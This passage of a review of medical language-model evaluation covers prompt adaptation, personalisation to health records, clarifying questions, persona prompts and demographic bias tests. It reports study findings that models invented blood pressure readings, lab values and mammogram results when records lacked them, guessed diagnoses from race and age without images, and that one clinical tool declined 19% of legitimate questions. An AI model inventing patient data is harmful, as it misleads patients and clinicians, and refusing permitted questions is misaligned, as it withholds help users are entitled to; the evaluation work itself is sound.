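| Original, 25 examples from the first hospital | Original | 67.3 | 78.9% | 69.1 | 82.5% |
| Local terms, 25 examples from the first hospital | Original | 72.3 | 84.7% | 71.5 | 82.2% |
| Local terms, no examples | Accepts more synonyms | 70.3 | 77.5% | 69.2 | 78.5% |
| Local terms, 25 local examples | Accepts more synonyms | 77.4 | 85.8% | 76.8 | 82.7% |

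With the unchanged 25-example prompt, Kimi-K2 scored 9.7 points lower than at the first hospital and DeepSeek-V3 7.0 points lower. Adding local terms reduced both losses to just under 5 points. With local examples added too, both models scored slightly higher than at the first hospital. Wang and colleagues conclude that a new hospital can get good reports at relatively low cost, although they do not say how many hours experts spent.

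The benefit of the local examples is uncertain because the marking changed at the same time. DeepSeek-V3's similarity score was 0.8011 with both the first hospital's examples and the local ones, with the same spread. The two prompts without examples also have identical similarity scores. This could be a copying error, or the researchers may have marked the same outputs twice. If they did mark the same outputs twice, the more generous marking would explain all of DeepSeek-V3's apparent 5-point gain from local examples.

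Kimi-K2's results are more informative. Under the same marking, 25 local examples raised its score by 7 points compared with no examples. But with local rather than borrowed examples, its similarity score, which should not depend on the list of synonyms, was no higher, and its first diagnosis was right only about 1 percentage point more often. Examples clearly helped, but these results do not show that they have to be local. Marking all five sets of outputs with the same method would be an easy way to find out.

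The team also adapted its prompt to lung cancer CT reports at the first hospital. Given only a short description of its role, Kimi-K2 named the right first diagnosis in 32% of 1,692 reports. Detailed instructions for lung scans raised this to 63%, and 20 lung examples raised it to 78%. The prompt kept the same six-part structure, but specialists had to supply new content for seven parts of the chest and five classification systems, whereas the liver prompt had needed essentially one system. Experts may therefore have to redo most of their work for a new specialty, even if the template is easy to reuse.

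### Putting local names in the prompt

Sometimes a model fails only because its prompt doesn't explain a local term. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using a model to remove identifying details from 100 notes at Texas Children's Hospital. A general prompt listed standard identifiers such as names and dates, but the notes also contained local ones, such as "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings.

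With the general prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 of these local identifiers. A prompt that named four types of local identifier cut the number to 13, but the model also removed more text that it should have kept, and its precision (the share of removals that were correct) fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. Adding examples of what to keep raised precision to 82.9%, while the share of all identifiers that the model caught fell from 97.5% to 96.9%.

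Some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct removals. The models removed 414 details that the human annotators had not marked as identifying, and an expert who reviewed 49 of these judged all 49 to be identifying. When the annotations are incomplete, a locally adapted model can score worse because it has learned local terms that the annotators missed.

The prompt that named local identifiers did not help every model. It lowered the share of identifiers that MiniMax M2.5 caught by 14 percentage points, so a hospital should retest its prompt whenever it changes models. The researchers wrote the local instructions after studying Sonnet 4.6's errors on these notes, so the gain may be smaller on new notes. A team adapting the diabetes assistant could similarly study its errors on one set of Japanese records, add the missing abbreviations to the prompt, and measure the gain on a separate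 set.

### Reusing an older clinical model

Further training is expensive, and developers have to repeat it for each new general model. In *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) report that training Me-LLaMA, a clinical model built on Llama 2, took 129 billion tokens (pieces of text) and 160 high-end graphics processors. They propose a way to transfer what such a model has learned to a newer one without further training.

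At each step, the new model proposes its 20 most likely next tokens. The method then adjusts the score of each one:

adjusted score = log P(new model) + log P(old clinical model) − log P(old general model)

The difference between the last two terms shows how clinical training changed the older model's word probabilities. If clinical training made the word "perfusion" more likely in a certain context, the method makes it more likely in the new model's answer too. Subtracting the older general model is meant to keep its other weaknesses out of that answer.

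Ronaghi and colleagues combined Qwen3-30B with Me-LLaMA and tested them on six clinical tasks, using two measures for each. The combination beat Qwen3-30B alone on 8 of the 12 measures, while simply averaging the two models' probabilities beat Qwen3-30B on only 2. The share of treatment plans without identified risks rose from 63% to 71%, but the share of radiology summaries without identified risks fell from 65% to 57%. With only about 100 cases per task, either change could be due to chance.

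The method saves training but requires more computation for each answer, because three models have to run at once. It also needs access to the new model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. A hospital that already has a good clinical model could try the method on its own tasks, but the mixed results are not a strong reason to build a clinical model for this purpose.

### Does medical specialisation help?

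General models outscored two specialised medical tools on 500 HealthBench items in the *Nature Medicine* comparison by Oermann and colleagues, although companies that sell such tools promise better clinical performance than general models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 77 and 88 out of 100, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6 and UpToDate Expert AI scored 61.3, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

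The study's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the referees' reports and the replies by Vishwanath and colleagues, records serious objections to the first version. Besides the risk of contamination, meaning that general models had trained on the test questions, the referees objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench and that one OpenAI model marked the answers while a newer version of it was among the models tested. They also objected that specialised tools look up medical literature for clinicians, so a test of free-text conversation might be unfair to these tools.

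In response, the researchers added 100 private questions that clinicians had asked during routine care at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Twelve US doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4, three doctors to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. The researchers also included the AI summaries that appear in Google searches.

| System | Mean score from doctors (1 to 4) |
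|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

These questions had never been public, so contamination cannot explain the general models' lead on them, though it may have widened the gap on MedQA and HealthBench. The doctors often disagreed by a point on individual answers, but all 12 ranked the general models above the two specialised tools. The researchers found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, which suggests part of its problem was presentation. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence.

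The new questions only partly address the objection about intended use. They came from clinicians, and the doctors judged how clear the answers were for clinicians, which suits the specialised tools. But the clinicians had originally typed these questions into a GPT system, so the sample may favour questions that people think a general chatbot can handle. One referee pointed out that the study did not compare cost, speed or the quality of citations. A doctor who wants to check an answer against its source may care more about citations than style. Another referee noted that a specialised model had narrowly beaten the best general one on NOHARM, a test of clinical safety.

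The comparison is good evidence about the products on sale in February 2026, though OpenEvidence has released new models since then. It is weaker evidence about the effect of specialisation, because nobody outside the companies knows which underlying models the tools used. Their lower scores could come from an older or smaller model, the search system or the way they present answers. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it.

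The Japanese study of 2026 compares the general model gpt-oss-120b with Weblab-MedLLM, a version trained further on synthetic data from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and examinations. Weblab-MedLLM scored about 3 points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance, and clearly improved only in completeness. The two models also ran at different levels of compression, so they differed in more than their training. In the comparison of small models that Xia reported, the medically trained models were less accurate and less consistent in their diagnoses.

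By contrast, training a small Qwen model on Japanese text produced a large, clear gain. Training probably helps most when it supplies material that was rare in the general model's original training data. For a strong general model, that data already includes a great deal of published medicine, but it is much less likely to include which diabetes drugs the Japanese hospital stocks or where its doctors refer patients with failing kidneys. Staff can put those facts in a prompt or a searchable document within days and measure the gain before anyone pays for training.

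## Does the model fit its answer to the individual patient?

Staff can put a hospital's drug list in the prompt once, but the facts about the patient differ with every question. An answer has to fit the patient's clinical facts, such as kidney function and other medicines. It also has to suit the patient's literacy and emotional state, and their preferences and circumstances, such as a fear of injections or night shifts. The table gives an example of each for the diabetes assistant.

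| Kind of fit | Fact about the patient | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts | Kidney function has fallen to a level at which metformin is unsafe | Stop metformin and consider a medicine that is safe at that level |
| Communication | The patient reads with difficulty | The same medicine and dose, explained in short, plain sentences |
| Preferences and circumstances | The patient drives a lorry and worries about low blood sugar | Of the suitable medicines, one that rarely causes low blood sugar, with the reason |

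Clinical fit is the easiest to mark, because guidelines often establish the correct answer in advance. For communication, the model should adapt its wording to the patient without changing the medical content, so testers have to check both. Preferences matter most when several treatments are acceptable, and often only the patient can say which is best. If the record doesn't show what the patient wants, the correct response may be to ask.

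### A paired test of appropriate change

Testers check fit by adding one fact about the patient to a case and comparing the model's answers before and after. Clinicians decide beforehand whether the fact should change the advice and, if so, what the new advice should be. For example, severe kidney disease should change what the diabetes assistant recommends, but a wrist broken in childhood should not. Suppose two models each answer 50 pairs of cases of each kind (illustrative figures).

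| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Advice changed when it should (of 50) | 30 | 45 |
| Advice stayed the same when it should (of 50) | 45 | 25 |
| Pairs handled correctly (of 100) | 75 | 70 |
| Answers changed in total | 35 | 70 |

Counting changed answers would make Y look twice as personalised as X, although Y handles fewer pairs correctly. The number of correct pairs is a better measure, but it isn't enough to decide which model to buy. X's lead of five pairs could easily be due to chance, while the differences within each half of the test are too large to be easily explained by chance. X misses 20 necessary changes and Y misses five. If a missed change does more than a third more harm than a needless one, Y is the better choice on these 100 pairs. But most facts in a real record are irrelevant to a given question. If only one added fact in ten should change the advice, X would handle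 87% of them correctly and Y 54%. A hospital should therefore report the two halves separately and decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

The new advice must also be right. If the model advises stopping metformin in a patient with failing kidneys but replaces it with another unsuitable drug, it fails that pair. As in paraphrase tests, testers should run each version several times. They should also include some pairs in which both versions of the record already contain another relevant fact, such as a second medicine, because two medicines that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

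### What a health record adds

In recent US surveys, about a third of adults had asked a language model health questions in the past year, and 41% of those had uploaded personal medical information. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* and test how much a personal health record improves the answers. The team works at Google and tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

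The researchers paired 2,257 questions with 1,945 anonymised records from nine US health systems. The questions came from three sources:

- 885 were short web searches, which a model matched to patients who could plausibly have asked them.
- 516 were chatbot-style templates, which a model filled in with the patient's own conditions and medicines.
- 856 came from nurses' notes of patients' phone calls, with the record cut off at the date of the call.

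Gemini answered each question three times: with no patient record, with a summary of about 270 words (age, sex, diagnoses and medicines), and with the full clinical notes, which averaged almost 13,000 words. An automated grader marked every answer, and clinicians marked the answers to 95 of the questions. All the raters could see the full record. The table shows mean helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1.

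| Rater and questions | No record | Short summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader, all 2,257 questions | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Automated grader, the clinicians' 95 questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Clinicians, 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Clinicians, 22 web searches | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Clinicians, 27 chatbot templates | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Clinicians, 46 patient calls | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

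Answers were clearly more helpful with a patient's record, for all three kinds of question. In one example, the question was what a fast heart rate means, and the patient was a 16-year-old girl. Gemini gave a general explanation without her record, but with her full notes it connected her persistently fast heart rate with her weight loss and tiredness, and explained the tests her doctor had ordered.

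Clinicians saw no significant benefit from the full notes over the short summary, even though the notes were nearly 50 times as long. The automated grader rated the full notes higher, so a developer who relied on it alone might pay for much longer prompts that clinicians don't find more useful. The evidence on safety is weaker. Clinicians' ratings of overall harm improved from 0.72 without a record to 0.87 with the summary and 0.82 with the full notes, but neither gain was statistically significant. The full notes did significantly improve one narrower measure, the likelihood of harm.

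Some of the gain in helpfulness may come from the instructions Gemini received rather than from the records. When Gemini had a record, it was also told to answer directly, explain its reasoning and consider alternative diagnoses. Without a record, it received only the question. Sayres and colleagues report that other prompts they tried brought only modest improvements, which suggests that the records account for most of the gain. Having Gemini answer the same questions with the instructions but no record would measure the effect of the instructions. Having it answer with another patient's record would show whether raters reward the right details or any personal details.

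### Errors that come from the record

Records also led to new kinds of error. The most common was confusion about time, which the automated grader found in 2.8% of answers based on the summary and 5.7% of those based on the full notes. Gemini treated discontinued medicines as current and described events from years earlier as recent. When one patient asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, Gemini linked it to an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August.

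Gemini also invented data, such as blood pressure readings and laboratory values. It tended to do this when the summary left out the result needed to answer a question. For example, it made up mammogram results when it had only the summary, but correctly reported that they were missing when it had the full notes. The diabetes assistant could fail in the same way if it received a list of diagnoses and a question about "my last kidney test".

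Other answers relied too heavily on the record. Asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini gave only causes that fitted the patient's past diagnoses, and a clinician judged the answer potentially harmful. In another case, Gemini correctly identified that a patient had a history of blood clots and took a combined contraceptive pill, but it did not flag the combination as a concern. That answer would pass a test that only checks whether the relevant facts are mentioned.

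The researchers then added a second step to revise any answer that the automated grader had flagged. Time errors in the answers based on full notes fell from 162 to 4, and invented or misattributed facts from 57 to 23. These figures are probably too favourable, because the same grader found the errors and judged the corrections, and it can accept a revision that a clinician would reject.

### Safe in general, unsafe for this patient

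A grader also needs to know about the patient. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an automated grader rate the safety of health and financial advice twice, once for an unspecified user and once for a person described in a profile. Professionals in each field wrote the profiles, which ranged from low to high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person might have a chronic illness, be in debt and be isolated. For these people, the ratings of the same answers fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people of medium vulnerability, the ratings of health advice fell by about one point. For the least vulnerable, the general rating was, if anything, slightly too strict.

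To test whether the problem disappears when users say more about themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap. A test that puts a few obvious facts in the question can therefore still overestimate how safe the advice is for vulnerable patients.

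In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same rating method to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A model built a profile of each person from earlier conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated ChatGPT's replies with and without the profile. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower out of 7.

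When judged without the profile, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country, and adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were unsafe for the person asking. Fitness conversations changed most, going from among the safest to among the riskiest. Fasting or lifting heavy weights is harmless for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone who has an eating disorder or has recently had surgery.

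Both studies relied on automated graders, and neither measured harm to patients. A grader that has read a list of illnesses may become more cautious about all advice. Researchers could check this by giving the grader a different patient's profile. If it is responding to a real conflict between the advice and the patient, ratings should fall much less than they do with the patient's own profile. The profiles from real conversations show what ChatGPT could have known, and may include information it didn't have when it replied. Even so, the results are a good reason to give graders the patient's record, as Sayres and colleagues did.

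### Does the model ask for missing facts?

Sometimes neither the question nor the record contains a fact that the answer depends on. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example of a patient who asks what to take for a headache without mentioning other medicines or past illnesses. Rewriting the question more clearly does not help, because it does not add those facts.

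In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), three models answered 58% to 69% of clinical questions correctly with limited information and 86% to 91% with full information. A model that asked exactly the right questions to get the missing information could therefore gain 22 to 28 percentage points in accuracy.

Models differ widely in how often they ask for missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort reports of patient-safety incidents, and 1,362 of its cases lack a necessary fact. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models asked about one question per case, while the three medically specialised models almost never asked any. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions in most cases, but rarely about the missing fact. Judged only by the number of questions, it would have seemed the most careful model, although it was one of the worst performers.

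The reverse test, which removes a necessary fact, can be paired with a run on the complete record. The diabetes assistant should ask for the result only when it is missing, so a model that always asks would fail half the test. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) helps with marking because it separates essential questions from merely useful ones and gives credit for a good question even if the patient can't answer it.

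An easier test offers "not enough information" as an option. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the correct option or necessary information from 100 MedQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of the intact questions correctly. In the two altered versions, it still chose a definite but wrong answer 18 and 20 times, even though the prompt pointed out the option to decline, a hint that patients' questions do not contain.

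Evidence is mixed on whether telling a model to ask questions improves its answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that such an instruction lowered diagnostic performance in MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which the model can request further facts about a patient. But in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), all four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional when a prompt told them to identify missing information, ask focused questions and state their assumptions. The second test used newer models, and the marking may explain part of the difference. A rubric can reward a sensible question directly, whereas a diagnostic test rewards it only if the final diagnosis improves.

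Background information cannot replace facts about the patient's current situation. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), seven models helped patients care for a wound at home. The average share of faulty replies fell from 68% to 63% when the models received the written procedure, and to 55% when they also received the aftercare leaflet. But the models could learn only the next step from the procedure, not whether the patient had finished the current one. Models sometimes confirmed that an object was the right one even though they could not see it.

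### Simpler words, same advice

Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026), in *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, tested whether models can adjust how they communicate. They gave four models the profile of one older patient and a single question asking for medical advice to improve quality of life. Each prompt specified one of five emotional levels, from a blunt patient who dislikes emotional language to a very anxious one who needs reassurance, and one of three literacy levels. The prompts also came in three lengths, so each model gave 45 answers, for a total of 180. Two of the researchers judged which emotional and literacy levels each answer suited.

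The models adjusted well to literacy. The published averages imply that only six of the 180 answers missed the intended level. Emotional tone was harder, with 36 answers one level off. The small local model, Gemma 3 27B, did worst with short prompts, missing the tone in seven of 15 answers. With medium-length prompts, it missed only one.

The models were much worse at recognising these levels in text. When they classified their own answers, they often labelled those written for low literacy or for blunt patients as closer to the middle of the scale. Casino and colleagues infer that a model may be able to write simply but fail to notice when a patient needs it to. This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly, because the models classified their own answers instead of messages from patients. Researchers could test it by giving models real messages from people whose literacy they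 had measured separately, without stating the level in the prompt.

The study also did not check whether the simplified answers kept the medical content. An answer that leaves out when to stop a medicine is unsafe, even if it has the right reading level. Testers of the diabetes assistant could list the medicines, doses and warnings in each version and require the lists to match. They could then ask patients to explain in their own words what they would do next, because agreement between two researchers that a text is simple doesn't establish that patients understand it. The study covered only one patient and one question, so its results are only a first indication of how models would perform across a clinic.

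### Telling the model to be a doctor

Developers often begin a prompt with a role, such as "You are an emergency physician", hoping to get more expert answers. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five medical models. The test used 1,466 cases of suspected stroke or mini-stroke from an emergency department and 201 routine cases. The models classified each patient as needing self-care, routine care or emergency care.

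Giving the models the role of an emergency doctor or nurse raised their accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The same roles lowered accuracy on routine cases by about 10 points. The two effects largely cancelled out when averaged over all cases.

The roles also made models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points, which may explain much of the result. Choosing emergency care more often helps in a group where most patients need it and hurts in a group where few do, even if the model is no better at identifying which patients need it. In the paired test, such a model would resemble Y, which makes more of the necessary changes but also more needless ones.

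Adding "bold" or "cautious" to the role had no consistent effect across models. The cautious doctor sent more patients to emergency care than the bold one in some models and fewer in others. Three clinicians tended to prefer the medical roles' answers on safety questions, but they had little confidence in nearly all their judgements of the models' reasoning about triage. Abdullahi and colleagues tested only emergency roles, so a family doctor's role might do better on routine cases. The diabetes assistant gets routine questions and occasional emergencies, so its developers should test any role on each kind separately.

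### Why common benchmarks miss fit

Few benchmarks for personal health data test whether advice suits the person. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, analysed 53,587 tasks in eight benchmarks that use data people collect about themselves, such as sleep, steps and glucose readings. Of the 27,801 task examples they sorted by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis. Most of these only required the model to look up, add up or average values, for example to find yesterday's step count. The remaining 0.5% asked for advice, checks on data quality or help with setting up tracking.

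Good advice depends on reading the data correctly, but reading the data does not involve deciding what they mean for the patient. The test conditions were also unrealistically simple. Every benchmark that other researchers could reuse allowed only a single exchange, so a model could not ask a question and use the reply. One benchmark labelled questions that needed clarification as unanswerable. Some tasks made no sense, such as "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?"

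The 99.5% figure should be read with caution. A language model did much of the sorting, with about 90% accuracy, so the exact size of such small categories is uncertain. The count also omits DM-Bench, a diabetes benchmark whose 360,600 examples are not public. It deliberately excludes tests of clinical decisions, so the finding applies to self-tracked data and not to every medical benchmark. Still, even if some examples were sorted incorrectly, they are very unlikely to be tests of advice.

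Existing data could support better tests. Testers could ask the model whether the patient should change an evening insulin dose, instead of asking for last week's average glucose. They would ask once with steady readings and once with three low readings overnight.

The way answers are scored can also hide poor fit. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhang and Li (2026) trained three small models on outpatient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. They compared the models' recommendations with what the doctors wrote, using scores such as BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words. Training raised the best model's BLEU-4 score from 50.8 to 67.9.

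Matching the doctor's wording is weak evidence that an answer fits the patient. In one example, a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids came for a follow-up visit. His doctor prescribed insulin, a diabetes tablet and atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The trained model gave the same insulin and tablet at the same doses but left out the atorvastatin, the only medicine for his high blood lipids. Most of the words still matched, so the omission would lower the model's score only slightly.

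The matching insulin dose is also odd. The model recommended 11 units a day, but the input contained no weight, glucose reading or kidney result to base a dose on. The model may have learned a common local prescription or seen a very similar case in training. Either would raise its word-overlap score, as would giving every patient the department's usual treatment.

He and colleagues also had five endocrinologists rate 300 recommendations. The trained models averaged above 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but 32 recommendations (10.7%) were judged potentially risky by at least one doctor. These ratings are much more informative than a BLEU score, though the doctors could only judge the treatment against the facts they saw. Changing one fact in each case, such as kidney function, would show whether the model had used the facts at all.

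### Inferring preferences without stereotyping

Patients rarely list everything they care about, so a model must either ask or guess. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models uncover preferences by asking. A simulated user had up to three hidden preferences, and the model could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. Medical care was one of the five topics for personalised answers. Across all the tasks, which also included summaries and a guessing game, success ranged from 32% to 98% and generally fell as the number of preferences grew. In one conversation about restaurants, a model that began with broad questions discovered with its third question that the user avoided spicy food. Another model asked about regional dishes and festivals first and needed five questions to discover this. The models are now old, but the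 design would suit testing whether the diabetes assistant discovers a patient's fear of injections before recommending one.

Guessing from a profile is harder to evaluate. *VIBE-BENCH* (2026), by Jiang, Deng and colleagues, tests whether models can infer a person's personality from invented chats about work and hobbies, then give emotional support using a strategy that suits it. On average, models with no access to the chats used the strategy the benchmark expected for that person 21% of the time. Giving them the full history lowered this to 18%, while a summary raised it to 24%. Models trained on example answers came much closer to the reference wording but used the expected strategy only 18% of the time.

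However, a higher score would not necessarily be good for patients. The "right" strategy in this benchmark comes from average links between personality and ways of coping, not from anything the person said. Jiang and colleagues warn that such links are only weak starting assumptions that should not override what a user says, and that applying them too confidently can lead to stereotyping.

If the record says that a patient works nights, the diabetes assistant can reasonably ask whether an evening dose would be practical. If it infers from a surname that the patient eats a lot of rice, and adjusts the diet advice without asking, it is treating a guess about a group as a fact about a person. Even if such a guess is right for 70% of similar patients, the other 30% get advice that doesn't fit them. Whether labels such as sex or ethnicity change the treatment itself is a question of fairness between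 groups.

Testers can check for this with another set of pairs. In one version, the profile only hints at a preference, and the assistant should ask or offer a choice. In the other, the patient states a preference that contradicts the hint. For example, a retired accountant's profile might suggest a liking for detailed records, but the patient writes, "I don't want to count anything." The assistant should then propose a plan that needs no counting, as long as it is medically safe, and keep to it in later replies.

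## Does the model work equally well for all groups of patients?

An assistant can fit its advice to most patients and still serve one group badly. Suppose 5% of the clinic's patients have a learning disability, and the diabetes assistant gives acceptable advice to 62% of them and 92% of everybody else. Its overall average is 90.5%, only 1.5 points lower than it would be without the failure, so the failure would be easy to miss.

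Here the worst-group score is 62%, for patients with a learning disability, and the gap between the best and worst groups is 30 points. A hospital should look at both figures, because the gap can shrink without helping anybody. If an update lowered every other group's score to 70%, the gap would fall to 8 points, but patients with a learning disability would get the same poor advice as before.

The model with the best average score may not have the best score for its worst-performing group. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compares models that predict patients' risks. On one set of US hospital records, one model led for both sexes and for every racial group except Asian patients, for whom its AUROC was 50%, no better than chance. A small Llama model had the highest AUROC for its worst-performing racial group, but at 56.4%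 this was not much better than chance.

Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss gaps that affect overlapping groups, such as Black women. Suppose a model scores 90% for white women and Black men, and 80% for white men and Black women. If the four groups are equally large, it scores 85% for men, for women, for white patients and for Black patients, so testing sex and race separately would show no gap.

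### Real cases and swapped labels

A subgroup comparison scores the model on real cases from each group, which shows how well it serves each group but not why the scores differ. A label-change test checks whether the patient's group label affects the answer by changing only the words that identify the group, such as "man" to "woman". It doesn't measure how accurate the model is for real women.

In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to name patients' diagnoses from what emergency staff knew at the time of admission. Every model performed steadily worse as patients' age increased. A test that changes only the age stated in a patient's record could easily miss this decline, because replacing "45" with "82" does not add the long medication list and overlapping illnesses of a typical 82-year-old.

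Older patients may be harder to diagnose. A clinician diagnosed 1,000 of the same cases from the same information, so comparing that clinician's scores by age would help show how much of the decline is due to harder cases.

Subgroup comparisons also depend on reference answers that are equally reliable for each group. Li and colleagues checked what share of recorded diagnoses the evidence available at admission clearly supported, and found that it differed by at most 5 percentage points between groups. Treatment records can vary more between groups, as NICE found with the under-prescribing of SGLT-2 inhibitors.

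### What the label-change studies found

Some early fairness tests, such as EquityMedQA, used adversarial questions to provoke harmful answers. In the best-known label-change study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (summarised in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those labelled low-income. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple statistical comparisons.

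With so many answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each effect matters more. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases and 23 groups. Across all models, labels such as "Black" or "unhoused" raised the urgency score by only 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels had much larger effects on recommendations for mental health assessments. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for a patient labelled "unhoused" than for the same patient without a label.

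In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases built from real emergency records. The two versions of each case differed in the patient's gender and first name, and the models assigned each version one of five urgency levels. The swap changed the level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 underestimated the urgency of the female version about twice as often as that of the male version. Nemotron-3-Super changed the level most often, but its errors were split almost equally between the sexes, with slightly more against men.

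DeepSeek's urgency levels nevertheless matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, so a hospital that checked only this measure would have missed the bias. Removing the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the rate seen when the model answered the same case twice. This would not work for the diabetes assistant, which needs the patient's age to follow the guideline.

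In a November 2026 study of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews found much less bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, comparing each of seven combinations of race and sex with a white man in the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. On the 50 cases written by a clinical expert, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a 0–10 scale.

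When the researchers corrected for each model separately, six differences remained, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients. The answers depended far more on the choice of model than on the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, the share of answers that recommended the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. The models tested included smaller commercial ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest ones available at the time.

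These results conflict less than they appear to. In the 2024 version of the emergency study, race had a small effect on urgency, while the largest effects involved housing, sexuality and mental health. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that found harmful changes linked to homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use, but not to race, language or insurance. A developer who tests only race and sex could therefore miss the labels with the largest effects. Results also vary between models and countries. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tests three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication.

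Demographic labels may have more influence when clinical facts are missing. A Carnegie Mellon University student asked models to interpret medical images without providing them. The models invented a diagnosis based on the patient's age, gender and race 18% of the time, according to the university's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. For a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients. Fairness tests should therefore include both complete and incomplete records.

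### A flip rate can hide a bias

As with rewording, some answers change between runs even if the label has no effect. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran unchanged cases repeatedly on six models and found that 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of answers disagreed. They also show that, for a yes-or-no decision,

expected flip rate = average disagreement between reruns + δ²

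where δ is the difference that the label makes to the probability of a "yes".

Because δ is squared, a serious bias may change the flip rate very little. Suppose the diabetes assistant refers a patient to a specialist in 40% of runs if the record says "man" and 30% if it says "woman". Answers to the two versions differ in 46% of pairs, but answers to the same version differ in 45% of pairs on average. The disadvantage of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 1 point to the flip rate.

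Testers can find the bias by counting the changes in each direction. In 28% of pairs, the assistant refers the man but not the woman, and in 18% it does the reverse. McNemar's test checks whether this imbalance is larger than chance would produce. Opposite biases in different kinds of case can still cancel out, so testers should also look at each kind separately.

### Is the swapped patient realistic?

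Changing a demographic label in a real record can create an implausible patient. If testers change "man" to "woman", for example, the record may still mention a prostate examination. Some labels are also unrealistic in themselves, since few emergency notes describe anybody as "high-income". Explicit labels may also make a model unusually careful, so a test that uses them could underestimate bias in ordinary records, where a name or address often carries the same information.

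Names are more natural, but the results can depend on which names are chosen. In the pain study, Young and Matthews used two names for each group in one set of cases. Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but the average difference was 0.13 points compared with "Greg Baker" and only 0.01 compared with "Todd Walsh". If the researchers had used only "Greg Baker", they might have reported a bias against white men.

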